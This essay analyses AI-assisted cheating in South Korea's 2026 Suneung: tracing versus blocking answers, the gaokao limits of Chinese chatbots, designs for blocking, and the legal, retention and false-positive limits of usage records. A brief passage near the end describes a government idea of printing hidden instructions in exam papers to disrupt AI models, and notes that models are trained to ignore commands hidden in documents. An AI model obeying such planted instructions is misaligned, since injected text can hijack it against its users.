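An unnamed technology industry source told 윤홍집 that completely blocking cheating was practically impossible, however advanced communications technology became. But the source thought that the policy of tracing connection records after the exam would by itself discourage attempts. This opinion is not backed by data. AI companies also have a reason to prefer tracing over blocking answers, because tracing lets their services run normally during the exam.

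The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more consistently than the severity of the punishment. He and Greg Pogarsky had earlier tested this on cheating in *An Experimental Investigation of Deterrence* (2003), where participants could cheat on a trivia quiz to earn a cash bonus. Fewer of them cheated when detection was more likely, but a harsher penalty did not have the same effect. The result supports the general idea, but it can't be used to estimate how many test-takers the government's warning deterred, because the rewards and punishments are far larger in the Suneung.

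If the same holds for the Suneung, tracing was a more promising deterrent than the 10-year exam ban because, like the checks in the exam room, it could make punishment more certain. The ban and the threat of prison made punishment more severe.

I'd expect the gain in certainty to depend mostly on how investigators find their suspects.

To punish a cheat, the authorities have to suspect the right person and then confirm the suspicion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that invigilators, signal recordings and tip-offs bring one cheat in ten under suspicion, and that AI usage records raise the chance of confirming a case from 30 to 90 per cent. A cheat's overall risk of punishment then triples from 3 to 9 per cent, but remains low. If the companies searched all uploads and six cheats in ten came under suspicion, the risk would be 54 per cent. Lee's warning that cheats would certainly be caught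 would hold only with something like that wider search, which went beyond the promise Bae had described.

The warning could still have deterred cheating on 19 November even if the tracing behind it was weak, because deterrence depends on what people believe. A nervous 18-year-old thinking of hiding a phone would probably have taken it seriously, while someone who had planned for months, with a disguised camera and a borrowed account, had less to fear. Future cheats can also read about the gaps in tracing, since 윤홍집's article on the evening of the exam explained that on-device AI may leave no connection records and that an account in another person's name makes the user hard to identify.

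The warning will probably stop deterring cheats if few cases follow, because test-takers in 2027 will be able to see how many cheats the records exposed in 2026. The government would find a low number hard to interpret, since it could mean that the threat had worked or that the tracing had failed.

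## Whether AI services should have refused exam questions during exam hours

Tracing lets authorities punish a cheater weeks or months after the exam, when an honest applicant may already have lost a university place. Blocking answers during the exam would keep them from reaching the exam room. Two public figures in South Korea called for blocking in the three days before the Suneung. Chinese AI services had already done it two years in a row, for an exam with about 24 times as many test-takers.

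### Kang's and Park's demands

Kang Sung-tae, who runs a study website and is nicknamed the "god of study", appealed to AI companies in a YouTube video on 16 November. He asked them, including the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, not to answer when someone sends a photograph of an exam paper during exam hours (박정민, 2026, *'공부의 신' 강성태 "AI 기업들, 수능날 문제풀이 기능 막아달라"*). He reasoned that the answers mostly come from AI servers outside the exam room, and thought the companies could limit answers at set times without much technical difficulty. He said he felt like calling the companies himself or, as a last resort, contacting OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk.

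Kang presented this as something the companies could still do before the exam. Several well-known private tutors wanted the government to postpone it. Kang said he would have liked to join them, but that a week's delay was too short to obtain new anti-cheating equipment and would only wear out the test-takers. A change on an AI company's servers has the advantage that nobody has to deliver anything to the test sites.

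At a press conference on 18 November, the day before the exam, Park Jeong-hun, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, urged the government to ask Google and other large technology companies to stop their AI from solving Suneung questions during exam hours (박윤호, 2026, *박정훈 "구글 등에 수능 시간 AI 문제 풀이 차단 요청해야"*). He also announced bills, including one that would require AI companies to cooperate.

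The best reason to prefer blocking to tracing is that blocking works on cheaters nobody suspects. If a service refuses to answer an exam question, no one has to identify the sender, obtain a record or prove who was holding the phone. The cheater has to rely on what they know, and other applicants are not put at a disadvantage.

### What Chinese AI services did during the gaokao

The gaokao is China's national college entrance exam, held each June. About 13.4 million students took it in 2025, Ding (2025) reported for Bloomberg in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours that year. When users asked why, the chatbots displayed a message about keeping the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused questions about pictures of test papers. According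 to Qwen's message, the freeze ran from 7 to 10 June.

City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) has more detail on 2025, taken from Chinese newspapers. Kimi rejected every image. Doubao and Alibaba's Tongyi app, which runs on Qwen, rejected exam questions but still recognised ordinary landscape photos. Quark, another Alibaba app, closed its question-answering service but still identified general images.

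The companies were less definite about the 2026 exam when a Chinese newspaper asked them on 26 May that year. Doubao's customer service said it would suspend photo-based problem-solving but had not received an official notice. Tencent expected to repeat its 2025 policy. A representative of iFlytek, which makes speech and education software, had no concrete instructions but thought all the major models would probably apply some limit. Baidu made no commitment and said its business division had received no directive.

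Three days later the state broadcaster CCTV reported that all the main platforms it had contacted would stay open during the gaokao, with special controls on functions related to the exam. According to Asiae's *AI Also Pauses* (2026), the platforms would block photo recognition and explanations only during exam sessions and would still answer everyday questions. Homework apps for schoolchildren would restrict their answers during the same hours.

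Reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangdong newspaper, then tested the services outside a school in Shenzhen on 7 June, the first day of the exam (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？记者在考点实测！*, 2026). At 8:30, shortly before the first paper, they sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock exam paper. On an iPhone, Doubao replied that the function was closed for the exam and would return after each session. On a Huawei phone, it showed only a notice that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed. After the exam began, the reporters tried Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, which all refused too.

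| Service | Company | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Moonshot | Refused all images | No test reported |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | Suspended photo recognition | Refused a mock exam paper |
| Qwen and the Tongyi app | Alibaba | Accepted other images, refused exam papers | Refused a mock exam paper |
| Quark | Alibaba | Closed question answering, kept general image recognition | No test reported |
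| Doubao | ByteDance | Accepted other images, refused exam papers | Refused a mock exam paper |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Similar limits, no details | Refused a mock exam paper |

It is unclear whether the Chinese government ordered these limits. In April 2026 the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry held a joint conference on exam security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. The companies' answers in May suggest that they already expected to impose limits before receiving any written instruction, and they probably knew what the ministries wanted.

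These reports document the refusals well, but none gives a number of cheats stopped or compares cheating before and after the limits. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because Chinese test centres also use signal jammers and software that looks for abnormal behaviour. If the jammers work, a hidden phone cannot reach an AI service, so the service's refusal matters only where they fail. Some Chinese internet users made roughly this point when they asked why the limits were needed on top of such strict security. Others replied that the old methods of supervision were no longer enough against smart devices and fast AI. The sceptics' objection would be weaker in South Korea, where the exam rooms had no jammers.

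The tests all used images, so they do not show whether the services would have refused a typed exam question. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that the limits had inadvertently affected some university students.

### Bae's reason for not blocking

When a journalist brought up blocking at the 17 November briefing, Bae described two options and said neither was easy. In the exchange that 안 and 서 reproduce, the options were to tune a separate model for South Korea alone or to make a filter for it.

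To tune a model, a company trains it further to change its behavior, and it would then have to test and run a Korean version alongside the normal one. No company could sensibly do that in two days. A filter is separate software that checks what the user sends, or what the model is about to answer, without changing the model. Bae was probably right that a reliable filter would also have taken longer than two days.

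But a company can also turn off image input for users in one country, a cruder option that his answer did not cover. AI companies already offer different features in different countries, usually for legal reasons, and Kimi's blanket refusal in 2025 worked similarly. Kang's claim that blocking is technically easy is fair for this option but too optimistic for the others.

Han's remark that the whole country uses these services may point to another reason, concern for users who had nothing to do with the exam. Yet the government was willing to inconvenience such people in other ways. The emergency alert planned for exam morning would reach everyone at once, and Han acknowledged that officials had argued over it before deciding that the exam was important enough. When a journalist raised the charge of overreaction, deputy education minister Choi Eun-ok replied that an unfair Suneung would harm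 society more than a disaster would, so the situation called for overreaction. By that standard, a day without photo questions would have been a minor inconvenience.

The harder problem was getting the companies to agree. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao serve mainly Chinese users and answer to Chinese regulators, whereas the decision on the Suneung lay with head offices abroad, which had two days to make it. They would have had to explain to Korean customers why a paid service had stopped reading pictures. They may also have disliked the precedent, because other countries could ask for the same during their own exams. It isn't clear whether the government asked them to block answers and they refused, or whether it never asked. In the demand made the next day, Park assumed it had not asked.

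### Three ways to block, and the industry's objections

The companies could block answers in three main ways. They could turn off image input across South Korea for set hours. They could refuse requests that match the real exam questions, which the exam authority would supply. Or they could refuse anything that looks like an exam question, whether or not it is on that day's paper.

Most of the Chinese services seem to have filtered images of exam questions in general. In the Shenzhen test, reporters sent a mock paper, which a service that only compared uploads with the real gaokao questions would probably not have refused.

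On the day Kang posted his video, 최 gathered five reasons the AI industry thought a block was unrealistic. These reasons do not apply equally to the three designs.

People in the industry told 최 that AI cannot judge from a query alone whether the user is breaking a rule. Current models are very good at producing the right answer, but they do so regardless of who is asking or why. The industry people considered the tax accountant's case different from hacking, or from a model making things up, because the AI had worked as intended. One said the debate on AI safety had mostly been about how companies build models, whereas this problem arose after AI had become part of everyday life.

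This is true, but a service can refuse without knowing the motive. An image switch-off applies to everyone, whatever their motive. With question matching, the timing is strong evidence of cheating, since almost nobody has an innocent reason to send an unpublished Suneung question at 09:10. Only the exam-question filter relies on a guess, and if the guess is wrong, a student waits until the exam is over for help with a practice question. A service can therefore postpone an answer on much weaker evidence of intent than a court needs to convict someone.

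Question matching has a serious difficulty that the other two designs avoid, which is that companies would need the exam questions in advance. The question writers work in isolation to keep the exam secret. If the exam authority sent it to several foreign companies a week early, it would risk a leak far worse than cheating with a few hidden cameras.

The authority could instead send each paper at the moment the test-takers open it. The companies would need time to load the questions, so a cheat who photographed the first page immediately might still get an answer. If loading took ten minutes, matching would still cover the last 70 of the Korean paper's 80 minutes. The two sides would need a secure connection and at least one rehearsal, which was impossible between 17 and 19 November but seems manageable within a year.

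**Matching is less accurate when the question is spoken or only partly photographed.** The loss would depend on the subject. A few lines from a Korean reading question contain enough distinctive wording to identify it. But a short mathematics question may differ from an old one only in its numbers, so the companies would have to decide how close a match must be before they refuse.

Speech is less of a problem inside the exam room, where a test-taker can't read questions aloud, but an accomplice outside could do so after receiving the picture. A bigger weakness of the image switch-off is that it blocks every photograph, partial or complete, but not text. The accomplice could type the question instead. Many phones can also extract the text from a photo without help from an AI service, so a cheat could set up a hidden phone to send words instead of pictures. Some models would even do better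 with text, as Grok 4 did in the Chungnam test. Diagrams and formulas are harder to convert to text, so the switch-off would protect the mathematics paper better than the Korean one.

An exam-question filter could catch text and speech as well as pictures if the company applied it to all three. It could also catch incomplete questions, since they are still recognizable as questions.

**Blocking interferes with ordinary study.** According to one source, a service that refuses every question resembling an exam question restricts normal learning, but one that answers may be helping someone cheat. Students use these services for legitimate work such as going over mistakes, understanding a topic and polishing essays (Shan, 2026, *AI can assist preparation for taking 'gaokao' exams*).

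The objection is strongest against the exam-question filter, which is meant to refuse the kind of question that students practise on. Question matching largely avoids this problem, because hardly any honest user has the questions before the institute publishes them, and the companies can stop matching afterwards. The image switch-off would interfere with fewer kinds of study, because a student could still type, but it would also affect people who were not studying, such as someone translating a sign or a blind person who relies on AI to describe what is in front of them.

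Businesses would complain too, because many send documents to the same models through their own software. An insurer might be unable to process scanned claims that day if the switch-off included business customers. Exempting them would mean that someone could cheat using any small app that passes its users' pictures to a large company's model.

Blocking would be less disruptive for the Suneung, which lasts one day, than for the gaokao, whose exam hours are spread over up to four days. Doubao could restore its function after each gaokao session, but the Korean timetable leaves few gaps shared by all test-takers. Most started mathematics at 10:30, while those with severe visual impairments were still working on the Korean paper. Because the extra time adds up over the day, a block that covered everyone would have to run almost without a break from 8:40 until well into the evening.

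The industry's fear that screening would mean permanent surveillance does not apply to the image switch-off, because the company only needs to know which country a user is in and doesn't have to look at the pictures. The other two designs would require software to examine every request during the exam.

However, AI services already use automated checks to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. The harm to privacy depends mainly on what happens after the check. A company could refuse a question without storing anything extra about the refusal or telling anyone. The full check that Lee ordered would be more intrusive, because the government would learn whose uploads had matched. It would be odd to reject blocking on privacy grounds but accept the full check. The narrower promise that Bae described is easier to defend, but it works only if the company has kept everyone's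 conversations in case someone used one to cheat.

| Design | What it needs | What it misses | Whom it inconveniences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image switch-off | A control for each country and agreed hours | Typed and spoken questions | Anyone in South Korea who sends pictures, possibly including businesses |
| Question matching | The real questions, at the latest when each paper starts, and a check of every request | The first few minutes, short fragments and reworded questions | Almost nobody before the paper is published |
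| Exam-question filter | Software that recognises exam questions, and a check of every request | Questions that the user has disguised as something else | Students and teachers working on any similar question |

None of the three designs affects on-device AI or a service that has not agreed to take part. A block for South Korea alone would also depend on knowing where the user is, and a virtual private network can make a phone in Seoul appear to be in Tokyo. A relay laptop like the tax accountant's, but in another country, would avoid the block without hiding its location.

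Such gaps weaken blocking more than they weaken tracing, because a cheat who is refused knows at once that the method has failed. A small program written to pass on the pictures could try a second service whenever the first refused. With tracing, cheats do not find out until later whether they chose a safe service. Blocking would therefore work best against people who point a camera at the page and rely on an ordinary chatbot app. It might do little against someone who had prepared for months, as the tax accountant seems to have done.

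Even so, stopping unprepared cheats has some value, and the image switch-off was the only design that could realistically have been ready by 19 November. For the 2027 exam, question matching looks better because it disturbs the fewest honest users, and a year is enough time to work out how to supply the questions. Either design still allows tracing, because companies can keep records of refused uploads. An attempt to send question 12 at 09:10 would be nearly as useful to an investigator as a successful upload.

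### The industry's proposal

The industry did not reject every kind of answer limit. The longer-term division of work that a source at an AI service suggested to 최 includes one:

| Party | Duties under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Exam authorities | Decide which devices are allowed and how people may use them, supervise the exam rooms, check the evidence and make the final ruling |
| Device makers | Provide functions that show or restrict whether a device is filming, recording or connected to something outside |
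| AI companies | Limit answers and link their systems to the exam authority's, within a scope agreed with it |

This proposal allows AI companies to limit answers, but the source's aim seems to have been to prevent a company from deciding by itself what counts as cheating. Question matching would fit this division of work well, because the exam authority would define the forbidden questions and the company would only have to refuse them, not accuse anyone.

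The device makers' part is weaker. A large brand could add an exam mode to its smart glasses, and a test-taker who wore them openly could show an invigilator that the camera was off. But a company that sells cameras hidden in correction-tape dispensers has no interest in helping invigilators find them. In the remarks 최 quotes, the source also did not explain what would happen if an AI company declined to agree on a scope. That was the practical problem in November, when the government had the weaker bargaining position.

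### Which services limited themselves on 19 November

At least two Korean AI companies, Upstage and Pickle, announced limits of their own. Just after 1 a.m. on the day of the exam, 이데일리's *업스테이지·피클, 수능날 AI 사진 입력 막는다* (2026) reported that they would suspend image input during exam hours to stop people from photographing the paper and checking the answers with AI. This was the simplest design, and both companies were evidently prepared to adopt it at short notice.

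It can't have made much difference to cheating, because a test-taker could choose another service. It also only partly answers Bae, who was talking about foreign companies that would have to treat South Korea as a special case. A Korean company is more likely to have its customers and reputation at home.

There is no sign that any global company did the same. In *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*, 김 (2026) reported giving the exam's Korean paper to Claude and ChatGPT. Claude answered all 56 questions correctly in about two minutes, including both sets of electives, though test-takers answer only one. ChatGPT scored 76. The article appeared at 15:19 on exam day, when many test-takers were still working on their afternoon papers, so neither service was refusing all Suneung questions for the whole exam day.

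ChatGPT and Claude most likely worked normally throughout the exam, but the test of the services that afternoon does not quite prove it. The Korean paper had been public since 10:56, so a service that blocked questions only until they were published would have answered by then. However, such a block would have required matching users' questions to those in the exam, and Bae had said two days earlier that a filter for South Korea was not easy.

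Since then, the government has considered putting safeguards against AI in the exam papers themselves. *"정답 알려주지 마"…수능 문제에 경고 넣자 AI가 보인 반응* (이데일리, 2026) reported on 24 November that officials were considering printing hidden instructions in next year's papers to disrupt AI models' attempts to solve the questions. By 2 December, they were reviewing papers designed so that AI could not read them properly, according to *내년 수능 때는 재난 문자 안 간다...대신 정부가 선택한 '이것'* (김, 2026).

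The government would not need any company's consent, and because the obstacle would be in the photograph, it could affect Chinese services and on-device AI as well. Hidden instructions in particular may fail, though, because AI companies train their models to ignore the commands that attackers hide in web pages and documents to take control of AI systems. The better that training works, the less a hidden warning on an exam paper will achieve, unless the government persuades the companies to make an exception for it.

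## Whether the records can be obtained and can prove cheating

Exam papers that AI cannot read are a project for next year. No block on the foreign AI services is known for the 2026 exam, so the government had to rely on records of their use. Many of those records are probably in the United States, under laws that limit what a company may give a foreign government. Even if Korean police obtain them, the records show only what an account did, and police still have to connect the account to someone in an exam room.

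### What a promise can cover without a court order

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so if any of them is among the four companies, the first obstacle is the US Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act lets a provider disclose the content of a customer's messages only under a few exceptions, and a foreign government's request is not one of them. Other customer records have weaker protection. The act bars a provider from volunteering them to American authorities, but its definition of a government body excludes foreign ones, so it does not bar a provider from volunteering them to South Korea.

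In the invented case of the photograph at 09:10, only the picture and the AI's answer are content. A company could therefore choose to give Korean police the account holder's name, login times and IP address, but not the photograph. 정호원 reports that the science ministry described the promise as help with checking records of images taken during the exam and records from cloud AI analysis. If the ministry meant the images themselves, it described help that an American company is probably not allowed to volunteer.

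Congress wrote the act for email and rented computers, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. When a service processes customers' data, the act protects that data only if the provider holds it solely for storage or processing, so it might not protect chats that a company also uses to train its models. But OpenAI and Google require a search warrant before disclosing conversations even to American police, and neither has much reason to risk violating the act over an exam in South Korea.

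The act's exception for disclosure with the user's consent could be useful here. A test-taker under suspicion could also download their chat history and show it to the police. An innocent test-taker might be glad to do this, but finding no evidence of cheating in one account's history would not rule out the use of a second account.

The companies could also help without disclosing anyone's messages. They could preserve records they would otherwise delete and wait for a formal order. They could also compare uploads with the exam paper themselves and report only the number of matches. The government would then know how big the problem was without identifying anyone. No official seems to have suggested this.

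The "agreement" reported on 20 November probably changes little. *수능 끝나도 'AI 부정행위' 추적…시험장에 남은 무선 기록까지 살핀다* (김동원, 2026) uses the same Korean word, *hyeopyak*, for what officials had already described to Lee on 17 November, which makes it more likely that the agreement was the original promise under a new name. Even if it is new, a Korean ministry and an American company cannot agree to set aside an American statute.

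### The South Korean rules

South Korean law sets a different hurdle for each kind of record.

**Subscriber details** are the easiest to get. Under the Telecommunications Business Act, police can ask a provider for a customer's name, address and phone number without a warrant. They do this often, and 이데일리's *영장 없는 '통신이용자정보' 조회, 경찰만 14.4%↑…檢·국정원 '감소'* (2026) reports that their use of the power rose 14.4 per cent in the second half of 2025. But the provider may refuse. Naver and other large Korean internet companies stopped answering such requests in 2012, after an appeal court ordered Naver's operator to pay damages to a user. *A Study on the Improving Information Investigation Techniques to guarantee Internet Safety* (2023) discusses a challenge to the power in the Constitutional Court. In 2022 the court found fault with the law because it didn't require anyone to tell customers afterwards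 that their details had been obtained. The National Assembly has since added a duty to notify them.

**Communications records** can be obtained only with a court's permission. Under the Protection of Communications Secrets Act, a prosecutor or police officer must apply to a district court in writing and explain why. The education and science ministries cannot apply. They can analyse the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals that invigilators recorded, but must leave the carriers' logs to the police. 서울신문's *과거 커닝 잡겠다는데, ‘의심 수험생’ 통신 기록 볼 방법이 없다* (2026) described this problem in the tax accountants' exam the day before the 17 November briefing. The government was rechecking the scores of people who had passed in the previous three to five years, but it needed their consent or a warrant to see their communications records, and an unusually high score might not persuade a judge to issue one.

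With better grounds, permission should not be hard to get. Investigators' requests for phone numbers and internet logs rose 35 per cent in the second half of 2025, according to *작년 하반기 수사기관 통신 자료 요청 늘었다* (홍지후, 2026).

Police could also ask a carrier for every phone that used the base station near a school at 09:10. The law is normally stricter about such requests, allowing them only when other methods would be difficult. It relaxes this condition for crimes committed using telecommunications, which could well include cheating with a hidden phone. One application can cover many subscribers in the same case. The resulting list would include neighbours, passers-by and school staff. A phone in a test-taker's own name would stand out, since it should have been switched off, but many teenagers' phones are registered in a parent's name.

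Police need a court warrant to obtain a user's conversations with an AI service, 박은비 reports. They can serve one on a Korean company in Seoul. A foreign company's Korean office may not have access to users' chats, and its head office can reply that American law forbids it to comply.

The Personal Information Protection Act also restricts disclosure, and it applies to foreign companies with Korean users. The regulator fined OpenAI under the act in 2023 over its handling of a data leak. The act lets public bodies share personal data for criminal investigations, but private companies still need the user's consent or another legal basis. A company that volunteered login records could therefore break Korean law even if it complied with American law.

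Lee's full check would be harder to authorise than a request about one suspect, because it has no named target. The 2023 study examined a similar technique, geofencing, in which police ask a company for data on every device in a certain area. One concern raised in the study was that investigators collect more data on people who are not suspects. The same concern applies to the full check, which would select people by what they uploaded instead of where they were.

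### The treaty and the missing agreement

South Korea can formally request the photograph under its mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, which has been in force since 1997 and lets each country ask the other for evidence in criminal cases. Korean investigators send their request through the justice ministry in Seoul to the US Department of Justice. If American lawyers find the request sufficient, they apply to an American court for a warrant and serve it on the company, whose reply returns by the same route.

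The American court would want good reason to believe that the account contains evidence of a crime. It might also matter whether American law treats exam cheating as a crime. This is less of a concern because American prosecutors charged wealthy parents with fraud in 2019 in a scandal that included paid cheating on college entrance tests.

The main drawback of such requests is the wait, which a review group appointed by President Obama put at about ten months on average in 2013. At that pace, a request sent in early December 2026 would be answered in October 2027, when a student who had cheated to get into university would be in the second semester.

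Some countries have a faster route under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. It allows the US government to sign agreements that let a foreign country's authorities send orders, including orders for content, directly to American companies. By the end of 2025, only the United Kingdom and Australia had such agreements in force. There is no sign of one with South Korea, and 정호원 describes obtaining data from overseas AI companies as an unsolved problem.

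An agreement like Britain's would help with some Suneung cases, because it covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and obstruction of official duties by deception carries up to five. It would not help police check all accounts, because the CLOUD Act requires every order to specify a person, account, device or other identifier. For example, police could ask what one account did at 09:10, but not which accounts had uploaded question 12.

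Korean police can avoid much of this by getting the records from the suspect. With a warrant, they can seize the suspect's phone, and the chat history may be on it or in an account they can open from it. South Korea's Supreme Court accepted in 2017 that investigators with a suitable warrant could log in to a suspect's foreign email account using a password they had lawfully obtained. The same reasoning should apply to an AI account.

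Police took a similar route in investigating the law school test-taker with the perfect score. 최용락 (2026), in *경찰, 리트 만점자 'AI커닝' 의혹 수사 박차…수능 시험지 이어 휴대전화 확보*, reported on 29 November that police had obtained the person's phone by searching their home and other places, having already obtained Suneung papers. They were also looking into possible accomplices. The person has denied cheating, and seizing the phone does not prove that they cheated, but police obtained it only about two weeks after the public allegation.

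### How long the records last

Investigators cannot obtain a record that no longer exists, even with a warrant. The table shows the retention terms that the three companies published for personal accounts in late 2025. They revise these terms often, so different periods may have applied on exam day. The companies generally keep uploaded images for as long as the chat they belong to.

| Company | If the user deletes nothing | After the user deletes a chat | Main exceptions |
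|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kept indefinitely | Erased within 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons; temporary chats last up to 30 days |
| Google | Kept for 18 months unless the user changes the setting | Erased in about two months, and from backups within about six | Up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed, detached from the account; 72 hours if the user has turned off saved activity |
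| Anthropic | Kept indefinitely | Erased within 30 days | Up to five years for data from users who allow training; up to two years for chats flagged as breaking its rules |

Business customers and app developers have different terms, which often set shorter retention periods. A student who used a small homework app might therefore leave fewer records with the company whose model answered the question.

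Most users' records would still have existed in December 2026, which supports Bae's claim that they remain after the exam. The claim is weakest for people who cheated, because they have a reason to delete their records. If a user deleted a chat on the evening of 19 November, OpenAI or Anthropic could have erased it by 19 December. South Korea's Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission is accepting tip-offs about the exam until 19 January, 김동원 reports, so some tips may arrive after the best evidence has been erased.

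The companies could prevent this by preserving records early. In 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted because they might be evidence in a copyright case, which showed that the company is able to do so. That order covered deleted chats in bulk, which many users disliked. Preserving the accounts of a few suspects would be much less intrusive, but somebody has to identify the suspects within the 30 days.

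Carriers' records expire too. The decree that implements the communications secrecy law requires carriers to keep internet logs for at least three months and mobile base-station locations for a year. Carriers must keep the logs from this year's exam only until about 19 February 2027. On 30 November, 정용철 (2026) reported in *정부, 인터넷 로그기록 보관 1년 연장 검토…AI 부정행위 색출 목적에도 개인정보 관리 부담* that the science ministry was considering extending the three-month minimum for internet logs to a year. Critics pointed to the burden of storing so much personal data and the risk of leaks. The extension would apply to everyone who uses the internet in South Korea, which is a large intrusion on privacy for evidence about an exam held on one day a year.

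It would also come too late for the November 2025 Suneung. 손지혜 reports that the education ministry asked regional education offices to keep that exam's question papers and answer sheets until further notice. The carriers, however, were free to delete their internet logs from February 2026. A chat from the morning of the exam might survive if its owner never deleted it, and Google's default setting would keep it until May 2027. Police could then have the upload and the answer sheet, but no carrier log connecting them.

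### From an upload to a person

Even a complete set of records in the 09:10 case would establish only that somebody used a certain account to send a photograph of a secret exam question and that the service answered it. To convict the test-taker, a prosecutor would also have to show that the test-taker took the picture or received the answer.

The carrier's records cannot prove cheating because they don't show what the user sent or received. They may not even identify the right phone, since mobile carriers often put many customers behind the same public IP address. To pick out one connection, the carrier would then need an accurate time and enough technical detail from the AI company's log. If it succeeds, the carrier can name the subscriber, who may not be the user. 윤홍집 adds that if the device has been thrown away, it is even harder to prove that the test-taker brought it into the exam room.

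An account also doesn't reliably identify the person who used it. Families share paid subscriptions, and a person can be logged in on several devices. If the test-taker had an accomplice, as some cheats probably do, the upload would come from the accomplice's account, perhaps in another city. The record would then be evidence of cheating but would identify the accomplice instead of the test-taker.

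Investigators could compare the AI's answers with the student's answer sheet, but matching correct answers would be weak evidence, because good models and good students both get most questions right. Matching mistakes are more revealing. If one in ten honest test-takers would choose a particular wrong option on each of three questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, only about one in a thousand would choose all three. This kind of evidence will disappear as models improve. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon got full marks on this Suneung, so a student who cheated with either might have copied no mistakes.

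The authorities can void a test-taker's exam without proving AI use, because the Suneung's rules treat having a banned device, such as a phone, in the exam room as cheating. 김동원 reports that the education ministry announced 111 cases involving electronic devices this year, of which only five involved using a smart device during the exam. The ministry did not say whether those five test-takers got answers from AI. Proof of AI use matters more for a criminal charge, or when nobody found the test-taker's device.

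### Services and devices out of reach

The press identified two problems that better paperwork would not solve. One is that the talks left out Chinese services, whose records 윤홍집 expected to be harder to get. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give foreign police or courts data stored in China without official approval, so a Chinese company could not simply make the same promise as the four companies. South Korea would have to go through the Chinese government.

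The other gap in the records is AI that runs on the device itself. Proving cheating then depends on finding the device through invigilators, a tip-off or a search warrant, as it did before cloud AI existed.

If the companies find no exam questions among the uploads to their services, that would be good news about those services, but given these gaps, it would not prove that nobody cheated.

### Why a rare error still matters

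The records can also lead investigators to suspect innocent people. About 550,000 people were due to take the exam, according to CNA's *South Korea to check students after exam candidate used AI to cheat* (2026). If a screening method compared uploads with the exam paper, linked the accounts to test-takers and wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000 innocent people, it would still flag about 55 innocent people.

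A student could be falsely flagged if, for example, a younger brother at home used the family account at 09:10 to ask about a poem in his textbook that also appears in the Korean exam.

How bad 55 mistakes are depends on how many students actually cheat, which nobody knows. All the figures in the table are illustrations, not estimates, including the assumption that the method catches 80 per cent of cheats.

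| Real cheats | Cheats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 55 | 7% |
| 20 | 16 | 55 | 23% |
| 50 | 40 | 55 | 42% |
| 200 | 160 | 55 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 55 | 94% |

If fewer than about 70 people cheated, most of those flagged would be innocent. Even if 1,000 did, 55 innocent people would still be under suspicion, and the authorities could not tell from the match alone who they were.

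If the 1-in-10,000 error rate applied to each paper instead of the whole day, five papers would produce up to 275 false flags. A search of all AI users in South Korea, most of whom were not taking the exam, could produce more. At the same rate, five million users would mean 500 false flags, although checking names against the list of test-takers would remove many of them.

Evidence from the exam room can rule out most of the innocent people who were flagged. Suppose investigators look for a hidden device, a suspicious signal from the right room or an invigilator's report, and find at least one of these for half of the flagged cheats but only 1 in 100 of the flagged innocents. With 20 real cheats, that leaves eight of the 16 who were flagged and, on average, about half an innocent person. The share of real cheats among the suspects rises from 23 to 94 per cent, but the other eight flagged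 cheats get away.

A second piece of evidence helps only if it is independent of the first. A carrier's log and an AI company's log of the same connection are not independent, because both come from one phone. If a student's younger brother sent the question from that phone, both logs will show that it was sent, but neither will show that his sister was in an exam room without a phone. Evidence from the room can correct the mistake of attributing the question to her, because it concerns her rather than the phone.

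Some hearing aids and glucose monitors use Bluetooth, so a signal from a test-taker's seat may come from a permitted medical device.

In *커닝 잡는 AI, 억울한 의심도 막아야…수능 활용 조건은*, 김동원 (2026) asked education researchers about AI that watches test-takers through cameras, and their advice also suits upload matching. Park Hyung-bin of Seoul National University of Education said that an alert is a clue to check, and that an invigilator should make the final decision based on the situation in the room and the evidence. Park wanted developers to measure false alarms and missed cheats separately, and to check whether errors vary with disability or the use of assistive devices. A single accuracy figure would hide missed cheats, because a method that flagged nobody would be right about more than 99.9 per cent of test-takers even if 500 of them cheated.

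Park also wanted an appeals procedure in place before anyone uses such a system. Lee Cheong-ho of Sangmyung University proposed telling test-takers what data the authorities collect and destroying it after use. To appeal an upload match, the accused would need access to the company's record. Otherwise the sister could not show that the upload had come from a laptop at home.

### The government's reply

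The approach Bae described largely avoids this problem, because investigators check only people they already suspect. If they checked only the 111 test-takers caught with devices, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 0.01 false matches.

Bayes' rule shows why the order matters. The odds that a person cheated, after a match, are the odds before it multiplied by how many times likelier a match is for a cheat than for an innocent person. In the example above, the method flags 80 per cent of cheats and 0.01 per cent of innocent people, so the multiplier is 8,000. If 20 of 550,000 test-takers cheated, the odds for a random test-taker start at about 1 to 27,500, and a match raises them only to about 1 to 3.4. For a suspect with a one-in-five chance of guilt before the match, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the same match raises them to 2,000 to 1.

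This makes Bae's approach much safer than Lee's full check, as long as the original suspicion is sound. Many tip-offs will be sincere, but a reward of more than 100 million won also attracts guesses, and excellent students get very high marks without cheating. An innocent suspect may have their home searched before the records clear them. The companies' records can correct a false accusation only if they cover every service the suspect could have used, and investigators can never be sure that they do.

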